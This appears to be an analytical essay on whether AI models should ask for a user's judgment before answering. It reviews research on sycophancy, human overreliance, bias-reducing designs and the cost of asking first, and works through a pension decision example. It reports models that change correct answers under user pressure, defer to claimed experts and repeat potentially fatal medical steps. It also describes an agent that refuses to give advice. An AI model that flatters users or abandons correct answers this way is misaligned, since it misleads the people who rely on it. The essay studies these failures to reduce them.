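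Part of the 20-point gain after expert input comes from models repeating the expert's answer, so the gain is weaker evidence for asking first than it appears. A model that copied the expert's whole list would include the right diagnosis every time without any reasoning. The models also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which suggests that they did more than copy, but choosing from a short list is easier than thinking of the answer. Lopez and colleagues could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of copying. A user who already has the right answer gains only confidence when the model repeats it.

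The researchers also tracked 246 of the misleading next steps that clinicians had judged capable of harming a patient. They counted a step as repeated if the model recommended it in any of its 20 answers. Of the steps that could cause or hasten death, GPT-4o repeated 78%, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%.

These counts overstate what one user would see, because they combine the recommendations from 20 answers. They also include steps that a model would have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps, but it would probably have suggested most of them without the clinician's list, which raised its overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point.

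### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced the models in this study. Later tests show that the problem depends heavily on the model, though Gemini 3 Pro's results might suggest that it was already disappearing.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one test, a model judged whether the action in a short moral story was wrong, a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and the model answered again. The researchers also ran each conversation without the user's opinion, to see how often the model would have changed its verdict anyway. Compared with those runs, the opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5, but it made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often and GPT-5 mini 38.1 points more often.

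The user's opinion changed models' verdicts most when those verdicts were already inconsistent. On ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdict varied from one run to the next, the user's opinion raised its rate of switching by 91.7 percentage points, compared with 17.5 points on stories where it had always given the same verdict. This counts against asking for the user's judgment first, because people are especially likely to want an independent opinion on close decisions.

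Changing a moral verdict after hearing someone else's opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have correct answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. Counting changed answers would not distinguish between these two behaviors.

The user's apparent expertise also affects the model's answer. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models, mostly small or open ones, diagnose 1,035 written cases. The models then read a wrong diagnosis, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors without medical training. All seven ended up less accurate when it was attributed to clinicians than when it was attributed to neighbors, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. The two messages also differed in other wording, but when the researchers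 changed only the description of the source for GPT-5 mini, accuracy was still lower in the clinician version (64.9% against 71.8%). If an assistant asks for the user's judgment first, professionals may therefore influence its answer more than other users do. That is reasonable when they know more than the assistant, but harmful when they want it to catch their mistakes.

### What agreement does to the user's confidence

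An assistant's agreement can make people considerably more confident, so letting a user's stated view steer the answer can do more harm. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard a scripted AI recommendation that agreed with them in half of the cases and disagreed in the rest, whatever they had chosen. Confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement.

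The small fall in confidence combines two opposite reactions. After the AI disagreed, people who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident. People switched in 45.7% of disagreements, and they were then 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The researchers interpret the overall pattern as confirmation bias.

Part of the effect could be a sensible response to a false impression, since participants did not know that the researchers had arranged the agreement. Users are in the same position when an assistant adopts their view without saying so. The experiment had no group that heard the recommendation before choosing, so it can't show whether committing to an answer made the effect stronger.

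*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how agreement can mislead people even when everything the AI says is true. In the study, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the AI gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel more certain, although that sequence also fits the true rule.

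| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's ordinary behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The explanation requires no stubbornness from the user. A rational person who sees a new example *d* updates their belief in a hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

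p(*h* given *d*) ∝ p(*d* given *h*) × p(*h*)

People can learn from an example if it comes from the true process. But if the AI picks examples to fit a person's current guess, those examples will tend to support that guess whether or not it is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such people is the same after the example as before it. Each person becomes surer of their first guess, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

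The number game resembles repeated ask-first conversations because people stated a view before each new example. They did best when the AI ignored that view and showed random sequences. The random-sequence group lost the most participants before the final confidence rating (16%), which could have distorted its results somewhat. But a fivefold difference in finding the rule is hard to explain by dropout.

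Chatbots that agree with users can make them more certain of their opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, in which brief political conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts drove this effect, yet people considered the chatbots unbiased. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants, in which an AI that affirmed people's actions left them more convinced that they were in the right.

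A later study found weaker evidence that agreeable assistants inflate users' confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The average change in confidence did not differ significantly between the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement and the more agreeable versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the average. It still suggests that an agreeable assistant won't inflate confidence in every conversation.

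### Making the model harder to steer

Instructions can reduce sycophancy. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4 mini's answers to factual questions, 59.6% of its final answers were right in its ordinary version and 81.9% in Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version. But just telling a model not to be sycophantic may not be enough, and in *SWAY* (2026) some of the effect remained after that instruction. Asking the model to consider the question both as if the user's assumption were true and as if it were false brought measured sycophancy close to zero, although a Claude Haiku model overcorrected and began to lean against the user.

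More reasoning before the reply helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 in the diagnostic cases, but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can also make a model harder to correct. In a separate test, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute the model's final diagnosis. As they increased GPT-5's reasoning, the share of correct diagnoses it abandoned fell from 46% to 6%, but the share of wrong diagnoses it corrected when the clinician argued for the right one also fell, from 86% to 26%. GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted every correct argument and 97% of the incorrect ones.

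In the same test, a clinician's reasons for a plausible but wrong diagnosis made one model more likely to accept it and another less likely. GPT-5, run without extra reasoning, accepted the diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician simply asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 43% with reasons and 74% without. A developer would have to test the particular model before deciding whether the assistant should ask users for reasons along with their answer.

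A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the user is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by putting a statement of low confidence before the clinician's list. The statement recovered the right diagnoses lost to misleading input and preserved the gains from expert input. Sonnet 4.5, for example, included the right diagnosis in 70.5% of its answers without clinician input, 67.3% with misleading input, and 73.0% when the statement was added to that misleading input. However, neither this statement nor the other prompts they tried reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

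An ask-first assistant could ask how sure the user is and pass the answer to the model. But users who are confidently wrong would then influence the model more, so it may be safer for the developer to add the statement of doubt however sure the user claims to be.

Developers can also run the model several times and keep only what recurs. When Lopez and colleagues kept only next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 answers, the average share of potentially fatal suggestions that the model repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share for moderately harmful ones fell from 54.6% to 23.0%. The filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps.

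The benefit to a user would be smaller than these figures suggest, because the starting figures count anything that appeared even once in 20 answers. Repeating the question also can't filter out a suggestion that the model copies consistently. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

### Both sides answer before seeing the other

The most direct remedy is to have the model produce its answer before it receives the user's. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's independent list first when a model is easily swayed. An ask-first assistant can do this and hide its answer until the user has given theirs.

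The software has to withhold the user's view, since Everett and colleagues found that telling the model to disregard it did not work reliably. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests withholding in disputes. It compares instructions such as "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me" with sending the dispute to a blinded model, which receives two parties labeled by letter and no sign of which one is the user.

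There is also evidence that developers can often get a better judgment from a model by asking for it separately. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), when models judged a user's behavior to be wrong in an independent evaluation, they often left that judgment out of their reply to the user.

For the pension decision, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The woman gives her age and the two amounts, and asks which option to take. The model writes a full answer at once, but the software does not show it to her. The answer recommends the monthly payments, which overtake the lump sum when she is about 79 and a half.
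2. The software saves this answer so that nothing she writes later can alter it. Meanwhile, the assistant asks which way she is leaning and why. She waits no longer than in ordinary ask-first, because the model can write while she types.
3. She replies that she leans towards the lump sum, because of her family history and her mortgage.
4. The assistant shows her the saved answer and compares it with hers.

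The saved answer is independent of her view, but it is out of date because it leaves out relevant facts from her message. If she dies at 75, the monthly payments will total $211,200, which is $88,800 less than the lump sum, before counting any interest she could save by paying off the mortgage. But if the assistant read her whole message and switched to the lump sum, she could not tell whether her facts or her preference had changed its answer.

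The software can separate the effect of her facts from that of her stated preference by passing on only the facts. A fresh copy of the model would receive the original question, her family history and the mortgage, but not her preference. If this copy recommends the lump sum, the facts are enough to explain the change. If it still recommends the monthly payments, while a copy that reads her whole message recommends the lump sum, her stated preference is probably responsible. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the software would need to run both versions a few times on a close decision like this one.

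The assistant can then show the user the saved answer, the revised one, and the facts that explain the difference. It should show the saved answer word for word, because a model may still change an answer it has already committed to. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2% of all cases after receiving advice from supposed clinicians, and 88% of these wrong diagnoses were the ones the clinicians had suggested. Huang and Zhang found that including a model's own reasoning in the conversation, instead of just its verdict, reduced the effect of a user's opinion by only about 3 points on average.

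Her conclusion still has some influence after it is removed, because she chose those two facts to support it. She may not have mentioned that her relatives smoked and she never has, or that she has no other income. As in the number game, true information selected to fit a view can mislead a model that is never shown the view. The assistant can reduce this problem by asking neutral questions about her health, debts, other income and dependants before it writes the saved answer, and asking which way she leans only afterwards. That would also make the saved answer more useful, but it would add another round of questions.

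Some of what she writes may describe her aims rather than facts or conclusions. The best choice may depend on these, for example on whether being free of debt matters more to her than having a larger income at 90, so the fresh copy should be given her aims along with her facts. Her aims can be hard to separate from her answer, since "I'd rather have the money now" expresses both.

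## When asking first helps the decision, and what it costs

Asking first helps when the assistant is wrong and can hurt when it is right, so the overall effect depends mainly on how often the assistant is right.

Let *a* be the chance that the assistant's answer is right. Let *s* be the chance that the user ends up right when the assistant is right, and *r* the chance that the user ends up right when it is wrong. The user's overall chance of being right is then

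accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × r

Both *s* and *r* depend on the design, so s₀ and r₀ stand for answer-first and s₁ and r₁ for ask-first. Subtracting the answer-first accuracy from the ask-first accuracy gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a)(r₁ − r₀) − a(s₀ − s₁)

Asking for the user's judgment first helps on questions the assistant gets wrong, but hurts on questions it gets right, because some users keep a wrong answer of their own. As the assistant improves, the possible gain shrinks and the possible loss grows, so asking first becomes harder to justify.

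### A worked example

The meal experiment provides numbers for the formula. Its AI was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people were right 8% of the time with the plain designs and 27% of the time with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how often people were right when the AI was right, but it follows from the overall scores of 56% with the plain designs and 57% with forcing. Solving 0.56 = 0.75 × s₀ + 0.25 × 0.08 gives s₀ = 0.72, and the same calculation for forcing gives s₁ = 0.67.

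Forcing therefore raised people's scores by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 5 points when it was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the net gain was only about 1 point. The table shows the net effect at other levels of AI accuracy, assuming the 19-point gain and 5-point loss stayed the same.

| AI's accuracy | Gained on its mistakes | Lost on its correct answers | Net change (percentage points) |
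|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 2.5 | +7.0 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| 79% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.8 | −3.8 |

These figures are an illustration, not a result of the experiment. The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages, and the overall difference between the designs was not significant. Rounding of the overall scores alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 75% to 84%. Allowing for chance as well, the data are compatible with no loss, in which case forcing would help at any accuracy below 100%. The forcing figures also pool three designs, only one of which was ask-first.

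The two effects could also change as the AI improves. People who notice that an AI is nearly always right may stop overriding it, which would reduce the loss. The few mistakes a better AI makes may be harder to spot, which would reduce the gain.

Yan's experiment with trainee teachers compared the two orders directly and gives a second estimate of the break-even accuracy. Judging first multiplied the odds of being right by 1.91 when the advice was misleading and by 0.82 when it was correct, though the second effect was not significant. If 30% of the advice-first group had been right after misleading advice and 70% after correct advice, the break-even accuracy would be about 78%. If the teachers had been better at the task, with 50% and 90% right, it would be about 89%.

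The break-even point also varies between people in the meal experiment. Participants high in need for cognition were better at finding the right ingredient than those low in it (67% against 44%). Forcing moved the high scorers' overall results from 66% to 68% and the low scorers' from 45% to 44%. Neither change was significant, but taken at face value they put the break-even accuracy at 83% for high scorers and 71% for low scorers, which means an assistant needs less accuracy to justify simply giving its answer to people who are weaker at the task.

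Whether to ask first should depend on how accurate the assistant is on the question at hand. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on a difficult tenth of questions, which it can recognize. With the meal figures, asking first every time would lower users' accuracy by almost 4 points. Asking only on the difficult tenth would raise it by 4.6 points on those questions and leave it unchanged on the rest. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using the most effective forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. The AI's uncertainty would be one signal for identifying those cases.

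### Why pairs often do worse than the AI alone

Even where asking first helps, users might do better still by accepting every answer from the assistant, as they would have in the meal experiment. A very accurate assistant is hard to beat. By the formula, if the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user corrects 27% of its mistakes, the pair will be less accurate than the assistant alone if the user replaces more than about 1.4% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

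*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The second result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better, the pair beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

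The review illustrates this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to let it decide. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, asking first should help people most on subjects they know well.

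The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some entries may be wrong, but such errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern by accident. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe physician trials with the same outcome. In one, physicians made better decisions about treatment and care with GPT-4 than without it, but they were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone.

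The gap can be very large when the user is not an expert. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models, all now old, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenario. When participants described the scenario to the same models, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations. These participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than participants who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

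Part of the first loss arose because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the person supplied more later. Questions about symptoms could recover much of that loss. Asking people what they think is wrong might not, because several participants volunteered a theory, such as stress, and this narrowed the model's reply. The second loss arose when people received a relevant suggestion and did not use it. People might be more likely to do this if they have already committed to another explanation.

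Some people and AI systems do perform better together than either would without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an optimization algorithm and a language model proposed stock orders, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the person with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm, whichever did better. The person went last, so the gain did not come from asking for their judgment first.

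A stronger argument for asking first comes from studies that combine independent judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. An assistant can get the user's independent judgment only if it asks before it answers.

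However, one person and one assistant may not have enough information to tell whose answer to accept when they disagree. In the earlier two-option example, the AI was right in 73% of disagreements, so the best fixed rule is to side with it every time, which gives the same 80% accuracy as the AI alone. The person's answer can improve on this only if something indicates when to prefer it, such as how confident each of them is.

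People may learn when to prefer their own answer if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answer after each case. When people received both explanations and this feedback, human–AI pairs outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the data are also consistent with no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.31. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain these results. Still, a radiologist who later sees biopsy results can learn from them when to overrule an AI, but the woman with the pension will not know for decades whether she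 chose well.

Dividing the work may be more promising than having the person and the AI both do all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in most of the decision experiments, each made a complete decision. Their 2026 analysis found better results where the two handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation. Asking the woman which option she prefers makes her do the whole task as well. The assistant could instead ask what only she can tell it about her health, her debts and what she wants the money for, and do the arithmetic itself.

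### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every wrong decision equally, but some do more harm than others. Multiplying the first part by the harm from following wrong advice, and the second by the harm from rejecting right advice, accounts for this. With the meal figures and an assistant that is right 95% of the time, asking first is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than five times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

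For the pension, the cost of each mistake depends on what the assistant recommends. If it recommends the monthly payments, and she follows this advice and dies at 75, she and her heirs lose the $88,800 worked out earlier. If she rejects the advice and lives to 95, she gives up $295,200, again ignoring interest. The mistake that asking first might cause is then more than three times as costly as the one it might prevent, and the break-even accuracy falls from 79% to about 53%. If the assistant recommends the lump sum instead, the costs are reversed and the break-even rises to about 93%. An assistant that has already written its answer can determine which case applies before it asks.

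The time it takes to ask first hardly matters for a decision this large. Raising the chance of avoiding an $88,800 mistake by 1 percentage point is worth about $890, far more than a minute of typing. For everyday questions, the minute often matters more than the gain in accuracy. If asking first takes a minute and improves the chance of a right answer by 1 point, it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer would waste more than 100 minutes of the user's time, which is rarely the case when choosing a film or a recipe.

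In the swallowed battery case, asking first is dangerous because typing an answer takes time, and a parent who has just written that the child seems fine may also be slower to leave for the hospital.

Facts that only the user has can change the verdict on asking first more than anything else, because they improve the assistant's own answer. If such facts raise its accuracy from 85% to 95%, then under the meal figures, asking only for the facts before answering would improve the user's chance of being right by 6.4 points. Asking for both the facts and a judgment would improve it by only 2.6 points, because the judgment does more harm than good when the assistant is 95% accurate. The gain would be even smaller if the user's view also steered the assistant's answer.

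Asking people about facts and preferences can also make them check the answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday choices, such as picking earbuds or an apartment, with an assistant's help. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault that involved something they had been asked about. The woman with the pension might likewise assume that an assistant had handled her mortgage correctly because it had asked about it.

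This is a reason to show how each fact affected the recommendation, but not to stop asking for facts. In the example above, users would lose only 0.4 of the 6.4 points they had gained, even if the questions made them miss every mistake the assistant made. Zheng and colleagues did not ask anyone for a judgment, so their experiment can't show whether asking would have kept people more alert.

Finally, some questions have no single right answer, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The battery case involves no conflict of values, but only the woman can decide how much she values being free of debt now against having a larger income at 90. An assistant cannot be right about that 95% of the time. It can only be right about which option suits her aims, and it has to know them first. This is a strong reason to ask what matters to her before recommending anything. It is a weaker reason to ask which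 option she leans toward, because her leaning combines her aims with her guesses about how long she will live and how the sums work out.

### What asking costs the user

Chen and Gero (2026) measured these costs most directly in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They had 24 people write short answers on topics such as nuclear power, using an ordinary chatbot, six deliberately inconvenient ones and no AI. One of the six, "User Echo", was an ask-first design. After sending a request, the person had to write a tentative answer, and the chatbot then commented on it and added its own ideas.

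User Echo added about two minutes to a task that took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. With the extra step, people took longer on average than they did with no AI, so the chatbot no longer saved time. The physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis lost proportionally much less time, since their cases took over ten minutes each. Asking first therefore adds the most time, relative to the length of the task, when the task is quick.

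Delays can also make people give up on a conversation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. Congestion at the companies providing the models slowed some replies for reasons unrelated to the question. Doubling the wait for the first reply lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%. Nearly all the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest. Delays had a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use.

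These figures are only a rough guide to how many people would leave if the assistant asked first, because typing a reply is different from staring at a blank screen. They suggest that one short question would drive few people away and that a long exchange might drive away more. Losing follow-up questions could also reduce accuracy, because people sometimes discover that an answer is wrong by asking a follow-up.

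The same study reveals a problem for assistants that write their answer in advance and hide it until the user replies. The site sometimes displayed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually. Identical text won 57% of its decisive votes against a rival answer when it appeared gradually but only 29% when it appeared at once, and visitors were more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary chat, because these visitors were comparing two answers side by side. But an assistant that instantly displays a saved answer may lead users to reject good advice, which is already the main risk of asking first.

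People seem to find a single request for their view only mildly annoying. In Chen and Gero's study, User Echo raised frustration ratings by 2.29 points compared with the ordinary chatbot, the smallest increase among the six designs. A chatbot that rejected requests of fewer than 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the request raised them by 7.58 points. User Echo also increased people's sense that the writing was theirs by about one point on a five-point scale, but it did not significantly improve their memory of what they had written. Each person used it for only one short task.

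The annoyance could add up over months of use. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can learn how a particular user wants to be helped, including when to ask and when to act. Each simulated user had 99 sessions over four months of imagined work and home life. Agents with memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than agents with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it applied preferences in the wrong setting, such as a work preference at home. An assistant might therefore keep asking someone who has already made clear that they dislike being asked. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how much this would bother real people.

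Nobody appears to have measured how many people would leave an ask-first assistant before getting its answer. The nearest figure comes from *Having Lunch Now* (2025), which studied an agent that asks people about their plans for the day and how the day went. Of 336 conversations, 32.4% ended with the agent's last message unanswered, and 10 of the 12 participants left some questions without a full answer. But someone waiting for a recommendation has a reason to reply that these participants lacked.

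Even a modest dropout rate could cancel the benefit. In the meal experiment, people without AI did 15 points worse than people with forcing. The 1-point gain from forcing would therefore have disappeared if more than about one person in 15 had stopped using the AI and decided alone.

Some users have no basis for a view. A person who has never heard of either of two drugs can only guess which to prefer, and may then feel attached to the guess or embarrassed by it. Judging by the low scorers in the meal experiment, forcing may help less when people are weaker at the task, but those participants still knew something about food. None of the experiments measured what happens when people have to answer questions they know nothing about.

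There are no figures for tired or distressed users either. The time pressure that the pathologists worked under is different from fatigue or distress. Someone who has just received a cancer diagnosis and asks what it means may take "What do you think?" as a reluctance to help. They may also be unable to reason well enough for their own answer to protect them from a mistake. Results from paid volunteers may not apply to tired or distressed users.

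Users may also come to treat repeated requests for their judgment as a formality. Within a single session, one of Chen and Gero's participants padded requests to the chatbot with repeated letters to get past the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. With User Echo, people often wrote a real opinion instead, perhaps because the chatbot responded to it. No study has followed users of an ask-first assistant for months to see whether they keep giving real opinions. If their replies became empty, asking would take up their time without changing their decisions.

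### A rule for when to ask

These considerations lead to a rule with four steps.

1. If a delay could do harm, or a wrong answer would cost the user little, answer at once.
2. Otherwise, ask for any missing facts or aims that could change the recommendation.
3. Ask for the user's own judgment as well only if they have some basis for one and the assistant seriously doubts its answer. On the meal figures, that means less than about a four-in-five chance of being right. The threshold should be higher when following wrong advice would do more harm than rejecting right advice, and lower when the reverse is true.
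4. Ask only once, let the user skip the question, and give a full answer whatever they reply.

The four-in-five threshold is rough because it comes mainly from one experiment with pictures of food. A trainee who wants to practice may have good reason to answer first even when the assistant is almost certainly right.

For the swallowed battery, only the first step of the rule applies. For the pension, the assistant should ask about the woman's health, debts, other income and aims. If her answers clearly favor one option, it should recommend that option without asking which way she leans. If the two options are close because her relatives tended to die young and her mortgage is unpaid, it should ask for her view before giving its own.

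## Whether and how to train a model to ask first

The rule for when to ask doesn't specify who should apply it. Careful users can form a view before they type the question, a hospital or bank can build the step into its own product, and the developer of a general assistant could train the model to ask first by default. Supporters of training the model this way argue that people overrely on AI, that few will choose a slower assistant, and that a default would reach all users. They can add that people who think separately may catch errors that one widely used model would spread.

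### The case for a trained default

The experiments are strong evidence that people often follow wrong advice, but much weaker evidence that asking first helps. In the meal experiment, forcing recovered less than half of what people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, and in the psychiatry study it recovered nothing measurable. Overreliance justifies asking first only where the assistant is likely to be wrong.

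Overreliance may also be spreading to personal questions, which most of the experiments left out. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, searched 68,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations for people treating the model as an authority on questions such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. This use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger people. The prompts can't show whether people followed the answers, or whether the answers were bad.

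In the same study, 52 people donated their chat histories, 140,000 prompts in all, and saw an analysis of their own use. Many had not realized how often they handed such questions to a model and were unhappy about it once they knew. People are unlikely to switch on a setting that solves a problem they haven't noticed. But using a tool built to measure reliance may have led them to think reliance was bad, and someone who regrets asking so often may still not want to be questioned.

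*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) blames the industry's commitment to "zero-friction" design and argues for building friction into the interface. But people are right to avoid friction when choosing a film or a recipe.

Asking first by default would reach people who never open the settings menu. Most people keep the option they are given, and employers rely on this when they automatically enroll workers in a pension plan and let them opt out. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that Liu and colleagues, who ran the fraction experiments, want developers to redesign assistants to support users' autonomy and sometimes withhold help.

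A bad default also affects every user. On the meal figures, asking first lowers users' accuracy by 3.8 percentage points when the assistant is right 95% of the time. Over a million such questions, that would be about 38,000 more wrong decisions.

### Errors that everyone shares

When millions of people consult the same model, its mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose ten doctors ask one assistant about the same kind of case, and it is wrong. If each has an 8% chance of reaching the right answer anyway, as people did with the plain designs in the meal experiment, there is a 57% chance that at least one does. If each has a 27% chance, as people did with the forcing designs, that rises to 96%. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that the doctors make their mistakes independently.

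One dissenting doctor among ten helps only if the doctors compare their judgments and can tell who is right. The woman with the pension decides privately, so other people's independent thinking doesn't help her.

The developer could instead compare users' initial answers with the model's, which isn't possible when the assistant answers first. In the earlier two-option example, where users are right 60% of the time, about 40 users in 100 will disagree with the model's answer if it is right, and about 60 will if it is wrong. Chance would typically move these counts by only about five, so a developer who found that 60 of 100 users disagreed would have good reason to check the model's answer.

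None of the experiments tried this. It would fail wherever people share the model's misconceptions, which is probably common because models learn from human writing. It would also require a company to pool its users' opinions on private matters. The argument from shared errors works well for institutions that already compare judgments, such as hospitals with second readers, but it adds little to the case for questioning everyone who uses a chatbot.

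### Paternalism and the right to a direct answer

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. The woman with the pension is an adult who asked for a recommendation, and an ask-first assistant gives her an exercise first. She may have been thinking about the choice for weeks. If she already said in her first message which way she leans, the assistant should not ask, but a model that has learned a fixed routine might ask anyway.

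Defenders of asking first can reply that neither order is neutral, since answering immediately anchors the user on the assistant's answer and is also the developer's choice. This is true, but asking first is more intrusive because the user requested only an answer. The reply therefore justifies asking one question that the user can skip, but not withholding the answer until she responds.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that supports personal decisions by asking reflective questions. When participants wanted its opinion, it told them that it could not give advice. That suits people who have signed up to reflect, and nobody in the study had to reach a decision, but in a general assistant, withholding advice this way would amount to a refusal.

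The right to a direct answer matters less to people who don't want a recommendation from an AI. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, by wkiri, summarizes a study by Wiesenfeld and Nov of advice about health and finance. People wanted both the options and a recommendation from a human expert, but only the options from an AI. These are stated preferences, and someone facing an irreversible choice may feel differently. The findings suggest that an assistant could usefully ask whether a person wants a recommendation or only the options, which is easier to answer than which option they favor.

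The benefits would also be uneven. Chen and Gero found that the same constraint could help one writer stay involved and hinder another, depending on their goals and how they worked. Typing a reply also takes more effort for someone writing in a second language. Letting people skip the question reduces these burdens, but those most inclined to hand over their decisions are probably the most likely to skip it, so a skippable question may be most useful to people who already think for themselves.

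### Leaving it to professional products

These objections are much weaker at work. An employer can require a doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, just as it can require a second signature. It can also hide the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded one, and later show the doctor which diagnosis was right.

Lopez and colleagues add a technical reason for separate products. They attribute models' tendency to agree with doctors to training that developers optimized for consumers, and they expect that health systems will need access to that training to change this tendency. A hospital wants a model that forms its own hypotheses, even if this makes it less agreeable.

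But the woman with the pension will probably ask a general assistant, because she has no professional product to use. Companies that build professional products also depend on the underlying model to follow their instructions reliably. A developer could therefore train a general model to ask well when a business or user wants it to, and leave the behavior off for everyone else. This needs far less evidence than a universal default would, because the people affected, or their employers, have chosen it.

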